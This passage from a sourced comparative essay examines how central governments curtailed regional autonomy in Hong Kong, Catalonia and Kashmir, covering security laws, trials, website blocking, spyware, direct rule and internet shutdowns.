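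Hong Kong's Bar Association doubted that this was lawful, because Article 23 had left laws on secession and subversion to the city. Beijing answered that national security had always been the central government's responsibility. The city's courts could not settle the question, because the Court of Final Appeal held in February 2021 that it had no power to review the Congress's legislation for consistency with the Basic Law.

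The official translation, Hong Kong Government's *The Law of the People’s Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020), defines four offences:

- secession, with or without force;
- subversion, by force or "other unlawful means", which can consist of seriously disrupting the work of the city's government;
- terrorist activities, such as violence or sabotage meant to coerce a government or intimidate the public;
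- collusion with foreign or external forces, which includes asking another country to impose sanctions on China or Hong Kong.

The leading offenders in secession or subversion cases face ten years to life in prison. Anyone convicted of endangering national security loses the right to run for the legislature or hold public office.

The law also changed who controls enforcement. A new committee, chaired by the chief executive and supervised by Beijing, sets security policy, and no court can review its decisions. Beijing also has its own security office in the city. The 2020 law requires the office's staff to obey local law, as the Basic Law already required of central government offices in Hong Kong, but it puts their official acts outside local jurisdiction, so no Hong Kong court can enforce the duty. With Beijing's approval, the office can take over cases that involve serious threats or foreign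 complications. Mainland prosecutors and judges then handle them under mainland procedure.

All other national security cases stay in Hong Kong's courts, under special rules. Only judges designated by the chief executive may hear them. Each designation lasts a year, and a judge who says anything that endangers national security loses it. The secretary for justice can replace the jury with a panel of three judges. Hong Kong law normally presumes in favour of bail, but in these cases a judge can grant it only with sufficient grounds to believe that the defendant will not continue to endanger national security.

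Beijing can also interpret this law, and did so in December 2022. Jimmy Lai, a newspaper owner awaiting trial, did not get the London barrister he wanted, even though the Court of Final Appeal had agreed to it. The chief executive, John Lee, had asked the Standing Committee to interpret the law. It decided that courts needed a certificate from him on such questions, and that if they had not asked for one, his security committee could decide instead.

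Hong Kong manages its own finances, but it had to use them to help pay for the new system. The law requires the city's financial secretary to set up a special security fund from general revenue, free of the usual legal restrictions on spending. The legislature receives an annual report on the fund.

### New elections and the 2024 ordinance

In March 2021 the Standing Committee rewrote the election annexes itself, without the two-thirds local vote that they had required. The number of seats in the legislature changed as follows:

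| How members reach the legislature | Before 2021 | After 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct election by district | 35 | 20 |
| Functional constituencies, mostly professions and industries | 35 | 30 |
| Choice by the Election Committee, a body dominated by Beijing's supporters | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 90 |

After the 2021 electoral changes, district voters chose 22 percent of Legislative Council members, down from half. Candidates for every seat also needed nominations from the Election Committee and approval from a vetting panel, whose decisions they could not challenge in court. Turnout in the district vote fell from 58 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in 2021. In 2023 the government cut the number of directly elected district council seats from 452 to 88.

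The new legislature passed the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance unanimously in March 2024, eleven days after receiving the bill. The ordinance completed the Article 23 legislation that residents had blocked in 2003. It created an offence of external interference and raised the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten when a foreign force is involved.

### The trials

The trial of 47 democrats centred on a power in the Basic Law itself. If the legislature rejects the budget, the chief executive may dissolve the legislature. If the newly elected legislature rejects the same budget, the chief executive must resign. In July 2020 more than 600,000 people voted in an unofficial primary that the democrats held to choose candidates who could win more than half of the 70 seats. The democrats planned to veto the budget unless the government accepted their demands. The government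 postponed the election, citing the pandemic, and police arrested the organizers and candidates in January 2021.

Prosecutors charged the 47 with conspiracy to commit subversion. The trial judges held that using the veto indiscriminately to force the government to act would be an abuse of power, and so could count as "unlawful means". The courts acquitted two defendants and sentenced the other 45 to between four years and two months and ten years. An appeal failed in February 2026. In August the Court of Appeal allowed 11 of them to appeal to the top court, according to The Standard's *HK court grants 11 appellants' appeal to challenge 35+ subversion case convictions* (2026). One of the five questions for that court is whether invoking the veto shows an intent to subvert. If the convictions stand, legislators will risk prison for planning to use the veto, the legislature's strongest power.

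Lai's newspaper, *Apple Daily*, had supported the protests. In June 2021 the authorities froze its companies' assets under the security law. The paper could not pay its staff and closed a week later. Judges convicted Lai in December 2025 of conspiring to collude with foreign forces and to publish seditious material. He received a 20-year sentence on 9 February 2026, the harshest yet under the law, according to Global Voices' *Hong Kong media tycoon Jimmy Lai receives a 20-year jail sentence* (2026). In March his lawyer said Lai would not appeal.

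The government then asked the court to let it seize about US$15.7 million of Lai's assets. The Straits Times' *Judges postpone ruling on Jimmy Lai asset seizure for up to 6 months* reports that, at the hearing that ended on 1 December 2026, the government's lawyer called Lai a known source of funds for crimes against national security, while Lai's lawyer called the seizure an extra punishment that the law did not allow. According to The Witness, a Hong Kong court-news site, Lai's side asked how a man in prison could fund such crimes. Government lawyers replied that nobody could challenge the legality of the rules behind the seizure.

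Other cases also concerned political speech and advocacy. In September 2026 a court jailed three leaders of the group that had organized Hong Kong's annual vigils for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. It had found that their call to end one-party rule breached China's constitution, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Hong Kong sentences Tiananmen activists to between 5 and 7 years* (2026) reports. In November the activist Joshua Wong, who was due for release in January, was sentenced to ten years for collusion. He had pleaded guilty but has appealed against the sentence, according to ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term in Hong Kong* (2026).

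By early April 2026, police had arrested 394 people on suspicion of endangering national security, of whom 208 had been charged and 180 convicted. 香港中通社's *香港國安法公佈實施6年以來394人涉危害國安被捕* (2026) reports these figures from China's Ministry of State Security. Police made far more arrests over the 2019 protests, more than 10,000, but the people arrested in the security cases include much of the opposition's leadership, and long sentences for leaders make refusal riskier for everyone else.

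The courts still rule against the government in some cases. In March 2025 the Court of Final Appeal quashed the convictions of three vigil organizers who had refused to hand over information to the police. In 2026 another court overturned a separate fraud conviction against Lai. Judges can find that the government has failed to prove its case or misapplied a rule, but they cannot strike down the security law.

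### Website blocking and facial recognition

Article 43 of the security law lets police order a publisher or service provider to delete information. The implementing rules of July 2020 also let them order an internet provider to block access, if the secretary for security approves. In January 2021, a Hong Kong provider confirmed that it had blocked HKChronicles, a site that had published police officers' personal details. Police can also intercept the communications of national security suspects with the chief executive's approval, whereas in ordinary criminal cases they need a judge's approval.

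Hong Kong's police camera programme, SmartView, began in 2024. On 16 November 2026 police introduced facial recognition across the network, with national security among its permitted uses. They can search old footage for a face or request an alert when a person appears on camera. An officer of at least inspector rank must approve each search, and police may keep the facial recognition records for up to 180 days (Biometric Update, *Hong Kong to activate AI facial recognition across expanding SmartView network*). Police told the state-run Global Times that officers would review every match before acting on it (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

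Reports differ on the CCTV network's current size. The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* gives about 5,000 cameras, while The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* gives more than 10,000. Both give a target of 60,000 by 2028. At least four shopping malls have agreed to connect their cameras and are not required to tell shoppers. For now, police do not have enough computing power to run facial recognition on every camera.

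Police credit SmartView with more than 2,800 arrests, but they published that figure before they switched on facial recognition. The technology came too late to explain Hong Kong's loss of autonomy, since the opposition was already in prison, in exile or out of politics. It could make a new protest movement harder to organize, because police could identify participants far more easily.

### Beijing's case and the replies

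Beijing and the Hong Kong government argue that the law ended the violence of 2019 and targets only a tiny minority. The Ministry of State Security points out that Hong Kong still ranks first in the world for economic freedom and third as a financial centre. The security secretary, Chris Tang, has argued that no country's constitution lets citizens subvert its basic institutions and that the vigil organizers had a fair and open trial, as The Standard's *Chris Tang slams Hong Kong Alliance over constitutional subversion following landmark sentences* (2026) reports. Officials also argue that Hong Kong had no power of its own to lose, because its autonomy always came from the centre.

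The violence did stop, though pandemic rules also banned large gatherings from 2020 to 2022. The economic rankings show that Beijing left the markets largely alone, which it could do while taking away political freedom. The legal argument is mostly right about where the autonomy came from, but it doesn't address the complaint that China had made treaty promises about how it would use its power.

The UN Human Rights Committee monitors a treaty on civil and political rights that applies in Hong Kong. It asked about the security office's immunities and who could hold the office to account, according to a list of its questions from the advocacy group Human Rights in China. Then, in July 2022, the committee urged Hong Kong to repeal the security law and to stop applying it in the meantime. The Hong Kong government rejected the criticism and kept the law.

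Britain declared in March 2021 that China was in continuing breach of the Joint Declaration. Chinese officials had already called the treaty a historical document with no practical force. After Lai's sentencing, Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, described his prosecution as politically motivated. The most useful thing Britain could offer was a way out, through a visa route that opened in 2021 and that more than 150,000 people from Hong Kong had used by 2025. Weingast's theory relies on the threat of exit, but that threat does little to restrain Beijing here, because Beijing collects no taxes in Hong Kong and was content to lose many of the people who left.

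Hong Kong's reserves could have paid its officials through a very long dispute with Beijing, but the chief executive, who answered to Beijing, controlled the spending. After 2021, voters could no longer elect a legislature that would object.

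## Catalonia: the 2017 referendum, direct rule and digital suppression

In December 2017 Catalan voters elected a parliament that opposed the central government, which Hong Kong's voters can no longer do. Eight weeks earlier, Madrid had dismissed the Catalan government and dissolved the previous parliament for declaring independence.

Catalonia is a hard case because nobody had captured the Spanish state. Spain was a liberal democracy enforcing its constitution, and the Catalan government was defying a court order. It was also claiming a power it had never held, whereas the northern American states of the 1850s mostly withheld help they were entitled to withhold. The case therefore offers little evidence about whether a region can stop an autocrat, but it does show how quickly a modern central government can disable a rich, well-organized regional one.

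### The referendum law

Spain's 1978 constitution protects Catalonia's autonomy. Madrid cannot rewrite the region's basic law, the Statute of Autonomy, without the consent of the Catalan parliament and voters. But the constitution also proclaims the "indissoluble unity" of Spain, and Spanish courts have consistently held that this rules out a vote on secession. In 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down parts of a new statute that Catalans had approved in a referendum four years earlier. Huge protests followed, and support for independence grew during the economic slump.

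By 2017 pro-independence parties held 72 of the 135 seats in the Catalan parliament, having won just under 48 percent of the vote. This was a majority, but short of the 90 votes needed to amend the Statute of Autonomy. On 6 September, after most of the opposition had walked out, they passed a law calling a binding referendum for 1 October. The law set no minimum turnout and, by its own terms, took precedence over any conflicting rule. If Yes won, parliament was to declare independence within two days.

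The Constitutional Court suspended the law the next day. President Carles Puigdemont's government carried on with its preparations.

### Money and websites

Madrid first used its control over Catalonia's finances. The national government collected most of the region's taxes and had been lending to it since it lost access to bond markets during the slump. In mid-September the finance ministry began paying Catalan staff and the suppliers of essential services directly, and told banks to demand proof that other payments were lawful. Schools and hospitals kept running, so public employees never had to choose between their wages and loyalty to the Catalan government. The Basque Country, which collects nearly all its own taxes, would have been harder to control in this way.

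The campaign against the referendum's websites started on 13 September, when the Guardia Civil, a national police force with military status, seized the official site, referendum.cat. It had a warrant from Catalonia's High Court, which sits in Barcelona but belongs to Spain's single national judiciary. Two days later the court ordered puntCAT, the foundation that runs the .cat domain, to block any .cat address that "could be about or point to any content related to the referendum", according to CircleID's *Catalan Govt Claims Spanish Online Censorship Breaching EU Laws* (2017). About 120,000 addresses ended in .cat, and the Internet Governance Project pointed out that the order left the foundation to judge their content.

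PuntCAT complained to ICANN, the international body that coordinates domain names. ICANN's chief executive, Marby (2017), replied three months later in *CAT domain name judicial seizure warrant*, apologising for the delay. Police had raided the foundation's office long before then. On 20 September they arrested its head of IT, Pep Masoliver, on a charge of sedition and held him for 60 hours. Murphy (2017) reported the arrest the same day in *puntCAT head of IT charged with “sedition”*.

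Volunteers copied the seized site to addresses such as referendum.ninja and referendum.lol, which the .cat registry did not control. Internet providers then blocked the copies. OONI's *Evidence of Internet Censorship during Catalonia's Independence Referendum* (2017), based on tests that volunteers ran on three networks, confirmed that at least 25 sites were blocked, by two methods. Two providers tampered with DNS, the system that turns a site's name into a numerical address, so that it gave false answers. Users could get round this by switching to another company's DNS service. Telefónica's method was harder to evade, because the company intercepted requests for the sites and returned a page saying that the site was blocked.

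Jeremy Malcolm of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counted more than 140 blocked sites and services in EDRi's *No justification for internet censorship during Catalan referendum*. He noted that internet providers could act fast because they already blocked the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay under court orders. The broadest order, issued on 23 September, let the Guardia Civil block any future site with referendum content that a member of the Catalan government publicized on social media, without going back to a judge. Police also blocked the campaign sites of legal parties and a gateway to a worldwide file-storage network, most of whose content had nothing to do with Spain. People who set up mirror sites were summoned to court.

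On 29 September a court ordered Google to remove an app that told people where to vote. The Catalan government could write its own software but depended on an American company to distribute it.

### The vote and the declaration

Catalonia had about 17,000 police of its own, the Mossos d'Esquadra. In late September prosecutors assigned a Guardia Civil colonel to coordinate them, and Madrid sent in thousands of national officers. Police had already raided Catalan ministries, arrested senior officials and seized nearly ten million ballot papers.

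The vote went ahead anyway. Residents occupied schools to keep them open as polling stations. On the morning of 1 October, the Catalan government announced that people could vote at any station. This required an online register to stop them voting twice. Amazon took the register's server down within hours, according to OONI, and organizers switched to others. The Catalan police, the Mossos, closed few stations. National police forced their way into some and beat people who blocked them, injuring hundreds. Human Rights Watch judged the force excessive.

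Malcolm also wrote that the authorities shut down the internet at polling places. OONI had heard of connection problems there but had no data to confirm a shutdown. Even if he was right, the shutdown would have been far narrower than the complete one India later imposed on Kashmir.

Catalan officials reported more than 2.2 million ballots, 90 percent of them for independence. Citizen Lab's *CatalanGate* (2022) puts turnout at 42 percent, so about 38 percent of the electorate voted Yes. Most opponents stayed at home. Police had seized some ballots, and no independent body checked the count, because the referendum's electoral board had resigned when the Constitutional Court fined its members €12,000 a day. Roughly two million people wanted independence enough to risk facing riot police, but the vote does not establish that a majority supported it.

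Puigdemont declared independence on 10 October and suspended the declaration moments later, asking for talks. By then Catalonia's two largest banks had decided to move their legal headquarters elsewhere in Spain. More than 3,000 firms did the same by the end of the year, though few moved staff or factories. In this case, the threat of exit that Weingast describes weakened a region in its dispute with the central government, which had changed the rules to make leaving easier.

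On 27 October the Catalan parliament voted for independence, with most of the opposition absent again.

### Article 155

Article 155 of the constitution applies when a region fails in its legal duties or seriously harms the general interest. The national government must first warn the region's president. If the warning fails, the government can take "necessary measures" with the approval of an absolute majority of the Senate, the upper house. No government had used the article before. Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy's People's Party had an absolute majority in the Senate, and the Socialists, the main opposition, supported him.

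The Senate approved the measures on the day of the declaration. Rajoy dismissed Puigdemont and his ministers, dissolved the Catalan parliament and called an election for 21 December. Ministries in Madrid took over the Catalan departments. The interior ministry took over the Mossos and replaced their commander with his deputy. Rajoy had also planned to take control of the Catalan public broadcaster, but the Socialists persuaded him not to.

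| Measure | Capacity it disabled | Who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the referendum law | Legal authority | Constitutional Court |
| Direct payment of Catalonia's bills | Own revenue | Finance ministry |
| Registry raid, blocked sites, removal of the app | Communications, in part | Judges, carried out by national police |
| Coordination and then control of the Mossos | Own police | Prosecutors, then the interior ministry |
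| Dismissal of the government and parliament | Mandate, for eight weeks | Prime minister, with the Senate's approval |

The digital measures were the least effective of these. They made information harder to find, but people could still ask a neighbour where to vote and cast a paper ballot. Control of money, police and offices decided the outcome in October.

Almost no official resisted. Puigdemont left for Belgium with several ministers, others went to Madrid to face the courts, and the Mossos obeyed their new superiors. As in Prussia in 1932, taking over the ministry also brought control of the police. But on the first day of direct rule Rajoy set a date for returning power to Catalonia, which Papen had not done for Prussia.

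Turnout on 21 December was about 79 percent. Ciudadanos, which opposed independence, came first, but the pro-independence parties together won a majority of 70 seats with 47.5 percent of the vote. This restored their mandate, but the courts limited how they could use it. The Constitutional Court stopped parliament from electing Puigdemont by video link, and judges kept two other candidates in prison. The majority eventually chose Quim Torra, and direct rule ended when his ministers took office on 2 June 2018. The day before, Catalan pro-independence parties in the national parliament had helped the Socialists vote Rajoy out, which they could not have done if the centre had been captured.

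### The decree-law of 2019

In October 2019 the Supreme Court sentenced nine Catalan leaders to between 9 and 13 years in prison for sedition but rejected the more serious charge of rebellion. Protesters blocked Barcelona's airport, following instructions that an anonymous group, Tsunami Democràtic, sent online. A court ordered the group's websites closed.

On 31 October 2019, Pedro Sánchez's Socialist government issued Royal Decree-Law 14/2019 on digital administration and telecommunications. It covered the whole country, but its main target was a Catalan plan for a "digital republic" with its own online identities. The decree barred public bodies from identifying citizens through blockchain, a shared ledger that no single authority controls, until national law regulated the practice. It also required regions to get central approval for some other identification systems, and public bodies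 to keep sensitive records, such as tax and health data, on servers inside the European Union.

The decree also let the national government take over electronic communications networks, exceptionally and temporarily, when public order or security was at stake. An earlier law had allowed something similar for public security and national defence. Adding public order widened the power, because the term can cover a large protest. The text did not require a judge's approval, whereas in 2017 the authorities had needed a judge's order to block a website.

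The rule on servers protects residents' data from foreign governments, and a national standard for digital identity is useful. But a region can also use an identity system to run a vote without the central government's help, and the decree ruled out that option before Catalonia had built such a system.

### Pegasus and Candiru

Pegasus is spyware that gives its operator the contents of a phone. NSO Group, its Israeli maker, says it sells only to governments. In 2019 WhatsApp warned 1,400 users worldwide, including several Catalans, that someone had used Pegasus against them. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, then worked with Catalan organizations to find more cases. The researchers searched data from volunteers' phones for known traces of infection and for text messages with links to servers they had already tied to NSO.

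Researchers at Citizen Lab identified at least 65 people targeted with spyware. Sixty-three were targeted with Pegasus, and the researchers confirmed infections in 51 of them. Four people, including two of the 63, were targeted with Candiru, similar spyware for computers. The targets included members of the European Parliament, activists and lawyers. Every Catalan president since 2010 was targeted, though in Puigdemont's case through his wife, staff and associates. The campaigner Jordi Sànchez's phone was infected on 13 October 2017, three days before he went to prison. Two doctors seem to have been targeted only because of their son's political contacts.

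Most of the dated infections occurred in 2019 and 2020, so spyware does not explain the defeat of 2017. It could have had a larger effect on later politics, because it coincided with negotiations between the two governments, and a region cannot bargain well if the other side is reading its messages. Citizen Lab describes no use of AI in the operation. Software that sorts and summarizes messages could let an agency monitor many more people with the same staff, but this is an inference.

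Olivas Osuna (2023), in *The Pegasus spyware scandal*, criticises almost every part of Citizen Lab's study. Citizen Lab did not say how many phones it had tested, used no control group and, he says, apparently examined only people who favoured independence. Elies Campo, who coordinated the fieldwork, was both an activist and one of the reported targets. Citizen Lab also had to correct a clerical error that put the wrong politician on its list. Olivas Osuna's review has a political sponsor too, since a Ciudadanos member of the European Parliament published it and wrote its prologue.

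Given these criticisms, the study can't reliably show how common spying was or that only one side was spied on. The criticisms weaken the individual findings less. Amnesty International's technical team examined four of the phones with its own method and confirmed all four infections, though Olivas Osuna does not regard Amnesty as independent. He also says that deciding whether Spain had spied was outside the scope of his review.

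Citizen Lab had not firmly blamed any government, but it thought the circumstantial evidence pointed to Spain. Some of the bait messages contained details such as part of a target's tax number. In May 2022 Paz Esteban, the director of Spain's intelligence service, the CNI, confirmed some surveillance, telling a closed parliamentary committee that the agency had monitored 18 people with a judge's approval. The Nomad Today, citing El País, reported that they included Pere Aragonès, by then Catalonia's president. The government dismissed Esteban a few days later.

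The national ombudsman read the classified files and confirmed the authorizations. According to Ara's *The ombudsman backs spying on 18 people linked to the independence movement* (2022), he found the court orders detailed but said he could not question the judge's reasoning. He also suggested reviewing whether judicial oversight designed in 2002 for intercepting calls was adequate for software that can switch on a microphone.

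That leaves at least 47 of the 65 unexplained, and El Nacional noted that the ombudsman's report did not discuss the gap. Another Spanish agency might have been responsible. So might a foreign government, since someone also infected Sánchez's phone and press reports pointed to Morocco. Some of the findings might also be wrong. In July 2026 the Catalan National Assembly, a pro-independence group whose board members were among the targets, was still pressing UN human rights experts to act (ANC, 2026).

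### Was it proportionate?

The central government's defenders point first to the Catalans who did not want to leave Spain, hundreds of thousands of whom marched in Barcelona on 8 October 2017. The referendum law, which would have taken away their Spanish citizenship or changed what it meant, passed with a parliamentary majority too small to amend the region's own statute. Madison's warning about majorities in small territories applies to these Catalans. About nine in ten Catalan voters had approved the 1978 constitution, which lets anyone campaign for independence and seek an amendment. The defenders argue that ignoring an open breach of the constitution would have shown every region that it could disregard court rulings.

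Supporters of independence reply that the lawful route was unusable in practice, because a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds majorities in both houses of the national parliament and Catalans could never supply them. They had asked for years for a referendum agreed with the Spanish government. They describe the beatings, the long prison sentences and the hacking of defence lawyers as punishment for a political demand they had pursued peacefully.

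The case for stopping the declaration is strong. Any federation would have had to respond, and Spain did so through Article 155, with a vote, a time limit and an election. The case for some of the other measures is much weaker. The court had already suspended the ballot, so police did not need to beat voters to deny it legal force. The order of 23 September banned pages that nobody had yet written. A judge's approval makes the surveillance of 18 people lawful, but the public cannot tell whether it was necessary, because the reasons are secret. A captured central government could use the same powers and would not have to restore an elected parliament afterwards.

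### The amnesty

The leaders regained their freedom through bargaining in Madrid. Sánchez's government pardoned the nine prisoners in June 2021. After the 2023 election, Sánchez needed the votes of two Catalan parties to stay in office, and Puigdemont's party, Junts, demanded an amnesty in return. The amnesty law took effect in June 2024 and covers acts connected with the independence drive as far back as 2011. Courts have also applied it to police officers under investigation for the violence of 1 October. About 400 people had benefited by July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Court of Justice says it has no objection to amnesty*.

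Judges disagreed over how far the amnesty law went. On 1 July 2024 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to the embezzlement charges, which kept Puigdemont's case open. The Constitutional Court upheld the core of the law in June 2025. Reuters' *EU's top court upholds Spain's amnesty law for Catalan separatists* reports that on 16 July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice found no general conflict with European law, but objected to a rule that could force Spanish courts to lift some measures within two months, even while they awaited the EU court's answer.

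The Constitutional Court extended the amnesty to embezzlement on 6 October 2026, by seven votes to five. La Voz de Galicia's *El Tribunal Constitucional abre la puerta a Puigdemont al amnistiar la malversación* (2026) quotes the dissenters' complaint that their colleagues had usurped the Supreme Court's role. The investigating judge, Pablo Llarena, lifted the arrest warrants the same day. He still thought the Supreme Court's reading was legally sound but accepted that he had to follow the Constitutional Court's ruling, according to The Rio Times' *Spain’s Supreme Court Drops Puigdemont Case* (2026). The Supreme Court closed the case for good on 23 November, six days before a general election.

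The conservative opposition has always called the amnesty vote-buying, and Sánchez would hardly have offered it if he had not needed the votes. It gave Catalonia no new powers and no right to a referendum. Catalonia's president is now a Socialist, Salvador Illa. RTVE's *Puigdemont regresará a España el 12 de diciembre tras la amnistía* (2026) reports Puigdemont's announcement that he would return on 12 December and go straight to the Catalan parliament. He said that his worst loss in nine years abroad was the unity of the independence movement, which he suspected had gone before he left.

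## Kashmir: the end of special status and the communications shutdown

The Indian government ruled Jammu and Kashmir directly for more than six years, while Spain gave Catalonia back an elected government after seven months of direct rule. During those six years, the Indian government ended the state's autonomy, split the state in two and cut off its telephones and internet. The constitution required the state's consent for some of these steps, and the central government gave that consent itself.

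Jammu and Kashmir was India's only state with a Muslim majority. Pakistan also claims the territory, and an armed insurgency began there in 1989, so India's central government had a stronger security argument than Spain's had in Catalonia.

### Article 370 and the consent it required

The ruler of Jammu and Kashmir brought the state into India in October 1947, during an invasion by fighters from Pakistan, and gave the centre control only of defence, foreign affairs and communications. Article 370 of the Indian constitution protected this arrangement. India's president, who acts on the national cabinet's advice, could extend other parts of the constitution to the state only if the state government agreed. The president could end Article 370 only if the state's Constituent Assembly recommended it. That assembly wrote a constitution for the state and dissolved in 1957 without making a recommendation.

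A 1954 presidential order added two more protections. Parliament could not change the state's area, name or boundaries without its legislature's consent, and the state could reserve land, government jobs and scholarships for its permanent residents.

State governments had agreed to give up much of this autonomy before 2019. In 1953 the state's head, with Delhi's support, dismissed and jailed its prime minister, Sheikh Abdullah, who had negotiated the special status. Abdullah's successors accepted repeated extensions of central power.

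### Central rule over states

Article 356 lets the president take over any state whose government cannot be carried on according to the constitution. The president usually acts on a report from the state's governor, whom the centre appoints. Both houses of Parliament must approve the takeover and renew it every six months, normally for no more than three years. During the takeover, Parliament holds the powers of the state legislature. The centre has used Article 356 more than a hundred times, often against states run by its opponents. It has used it less freely since the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that judges could review its reasons.

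In June 2018 Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) left the coalition governing Jammu and Kashmir. Chief Minister Mehbooba Mufti resigned, and the governor took over. That November Mufti claimed to have a new majority, but the governor dissolved the assembly the same evening. She said she had tried to fax him her claim but his machine had not received it. President's rule under Article 356 followed on 19 December, and Parliament extended it in July 2019.

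### The orders of August 2019

On 5 August the president issued the Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Constitution (Application to Jammu and Kashmir) Order, 2019* (2019), which applied the whole Indian constitution to the state. It also provided that "Constituent Assembly" in Article 370 would be read as "Legislative Assembly". The state had no legislative assembly at the time, so Parliament could act in its place. The upper house recommended the end of Article 370 that day, and the lower house did so the next. The president then declared that the article had ceased to operate.

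Parliament also passed a law dividing the state into two union territories, which the central government administers. Jammu and Kashmir kept a legislature, but without power over police or public order, and Ladakh got no legislature. The law took effect on 31 October.

| Step | Whose agreement or views the constitution required | Who stood in |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the rest of the constitution to the state | The state government | The president, who had taken over its functions |
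| Ending Article 370 | The state's Constituent Assembly | Parliament, as the state's legislature |
| Dividing the state (rule for every state) | The state legislature, whose views do not bind Parliament | Parliament, giving its views to itself |
| Dividing the state (special rule of 1954) | The state legislature, whose consent was essential | Nobody, because the centre had suspended the rule in December 2018 |

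The order of 5 August recorded the "concurrence of the Government of State". Days earlier, the governor had told Kashmiri politicians that he knew of no plan to change the state's constitutional position.

Other states did little to help Kashmir. The bill to divide the state passed the upper house by 125 votes to 61 and the lower house by 370 to 70. Several parties that governed other states supported the government, including the Aam Aadmi Party, which ran Delhi and had long demanded full statehood for it. One explanation, based on De Figueiredo and Weingast's model, is that no other state had Kashmir's special status, so ending it did not look like a breach of a rule that protected them all. But demoting a whole state to a union territory set a precedent that could affect any of them.

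### The shutdown

The centre had sent tens of thousands of extra troops and told tourists and pilgrims to leave. On the night of 4–5 August the authorities cut off mobile, landline and internet service, then restored it in stages over eighteen months.

| Date | What returned |
|---|---|
| Mid-August to early September 2019 | Landlines, exchange by exchange |
| 14 October 2019 | Calls on mobile phones with monthly contracts |
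| Mid-January 2020 | Slow 2G mobile internet in parts of Jammu, for permitted sites only |
| 25 January 2020 | 2G across the territory, with 301 permitted sites |
| 4 March 2020 | Access to other sites, still at 2G speed |
| August 2020 | Faster 4G in two districts, as a trial |
| 5 February 2021 | 4G everywhere |

At first, the permitted sites were essential services such as banks and government agencies. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2020) reported that on 16 January districts in Kashmir still had no mobile access even to those sites, and that only major institutions there had broadband. The authorities in Kashmir blocked everything and then listed exceptions, whereas Spain had blocked particular sites in 2017. Cutting mobile data disconnects almost everyone online in India, because fewer than 4 percent of the country's internet subscribers had a wired connection in 2022, according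 to *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023).

The authorities also detained the people most likely to organize resistance. In November 2019, India's home ministry told Parliament that the authorities had arrested 5,161 people since 4 August and still held 609. They detained three former chief ministers and did not release the last of them, Mufti, until October 2020. All three spent part of that time under the Public Safety Act, a state law that allows detention without trial. Sheikh Abdullah introduced the law in 1978, and officials used it against his son Farooq in September 2019 and his grandson Omar in February 2020.

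The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated that businesses in the Kashmir Valley lost 178.8 billion rupees (about $2.5 billion) and nearly 500,000 jobs in the first four months. The chamber represents the businesses that lost money, and its total includes the effects of the curfew and the loss of tourism as well as the shutdown. Estimates for internet cuts alone often use a rough formula, which *Free Discontinuity Regression* traces to West (2016). It combines the size of the digital economy and the spread of mobile phones with an assumed multiplier for knock-on effects. *Free Discontinuity Regression* uses a better method, comparing places just inside and outside the boundary of a shutdown, but this measures only short-term effects.

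Evidence of medical harm comes mostly from doctors. In October 2019 doctors and hospital staff told The New York Times that at least a dozen patients had died because they could not call an ambulance or reach a hospital in time. Officials replied that hospitals were working normally. Nobody has published a reliable count of deaths.

### Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India

Anuradha Bhasin, editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the restrictions within days. The Supreme Court of India ruled five months later, on 10 January 2020, in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*. It held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, so any shutdown must be necessary, proportionate and temporary. It told the authorities to review every order every seven days and to publish each one so that people could challenge it in court.

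The court did not restore anyone's connection. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, describe the ruling as principled reasoning without relief for the 12.5 million people living through the longest internet shutdown any democracy had imposed. The government had not given the court all its orders, and the judges did not penalize it for that.

Three petitioners then asked the Supreme Court of India for 4G because doctors, pupils and businesses needed it during the pandemic. In May 2020 the court left the 2G limit in place and referred the question to a committee of senior officials from the central and territorial governments, the same governments that had imposed the limit and defended it in court.

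Compliance elsewhere in India has been poor. Human Rights Watch's *India: Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities* (2023) found that 18 of the 28 states shut down the internet in the three years after the ruling, and that 11 of those 18 did not publish their orders. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) counted 428 shutdowns since 2020 and found that most of the state governments responsible still kept the orders from the public. In November 2020 the centre limited each order to 15 days, but officials can issue another when it expires.

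State governments order most Indian shutdowns, sometimes just to stop cheating in exams. A state government can therefore use this power against its own residents, as Riker would have expected. In Kashmir in 2019, central rule gave the power to the central government's appointees.

### Do shutdowns reduce protest?

*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019), the best-known study of shutdowns in India, found that they were associated with more violence (a bandh is a general strike). It combined daily records of thousands of protests in 2016 with records of when and where the authorities cut the internet. In an article about the study in ThePrint, *From Sri Lanka to Kashmir, shutting down social media actually fuels more violence*, Rydzak reports that each further day of protest under a blackout was more violent than it would typically have been with the internet on. The effect on peaceful protest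 was inconsistent. He suggests that a peaceful march needs more coordination than a riot, so people who cannot communicate turn to cruder tactics.

This is a correlation from a single year. Officials tend to cut the internet when they expect trouble, so the coming violence may explain the shutdown. They may also choose their targets for political reasons, and *Strategic disruptions* (Miner, 2025) found that the pattern of Indian shutdowns fits that explanation.

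By contrast, *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) found that countries with internet shutdowns and government monitoring of social media tended to have fewer protests. This finding has a similar weakness, because governments that use these tools often repress protest in other ways too. Both findings could still be true, since shutdowns could make protests rarer and the remaining ones more violent.

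Kashmir had protests and clashes in August 2019 but no mass uprising. The shutdown may have helped prevent one, but so may the troops, the curfew and the arrests. The authorities had also cut mobile internet for months in 2016, after security forces killed a popular militant, but protests continued, so an internet cut alone was evidently not enough to stop them.

### The ruling of December 2023

The Supreme Court of India took more than four years to decide whether the end of special status was lawful. Five judges unanimously upheld the change but rejected part of the method used to make it (*In Re: Article 370 of the Constitution*, 2023).

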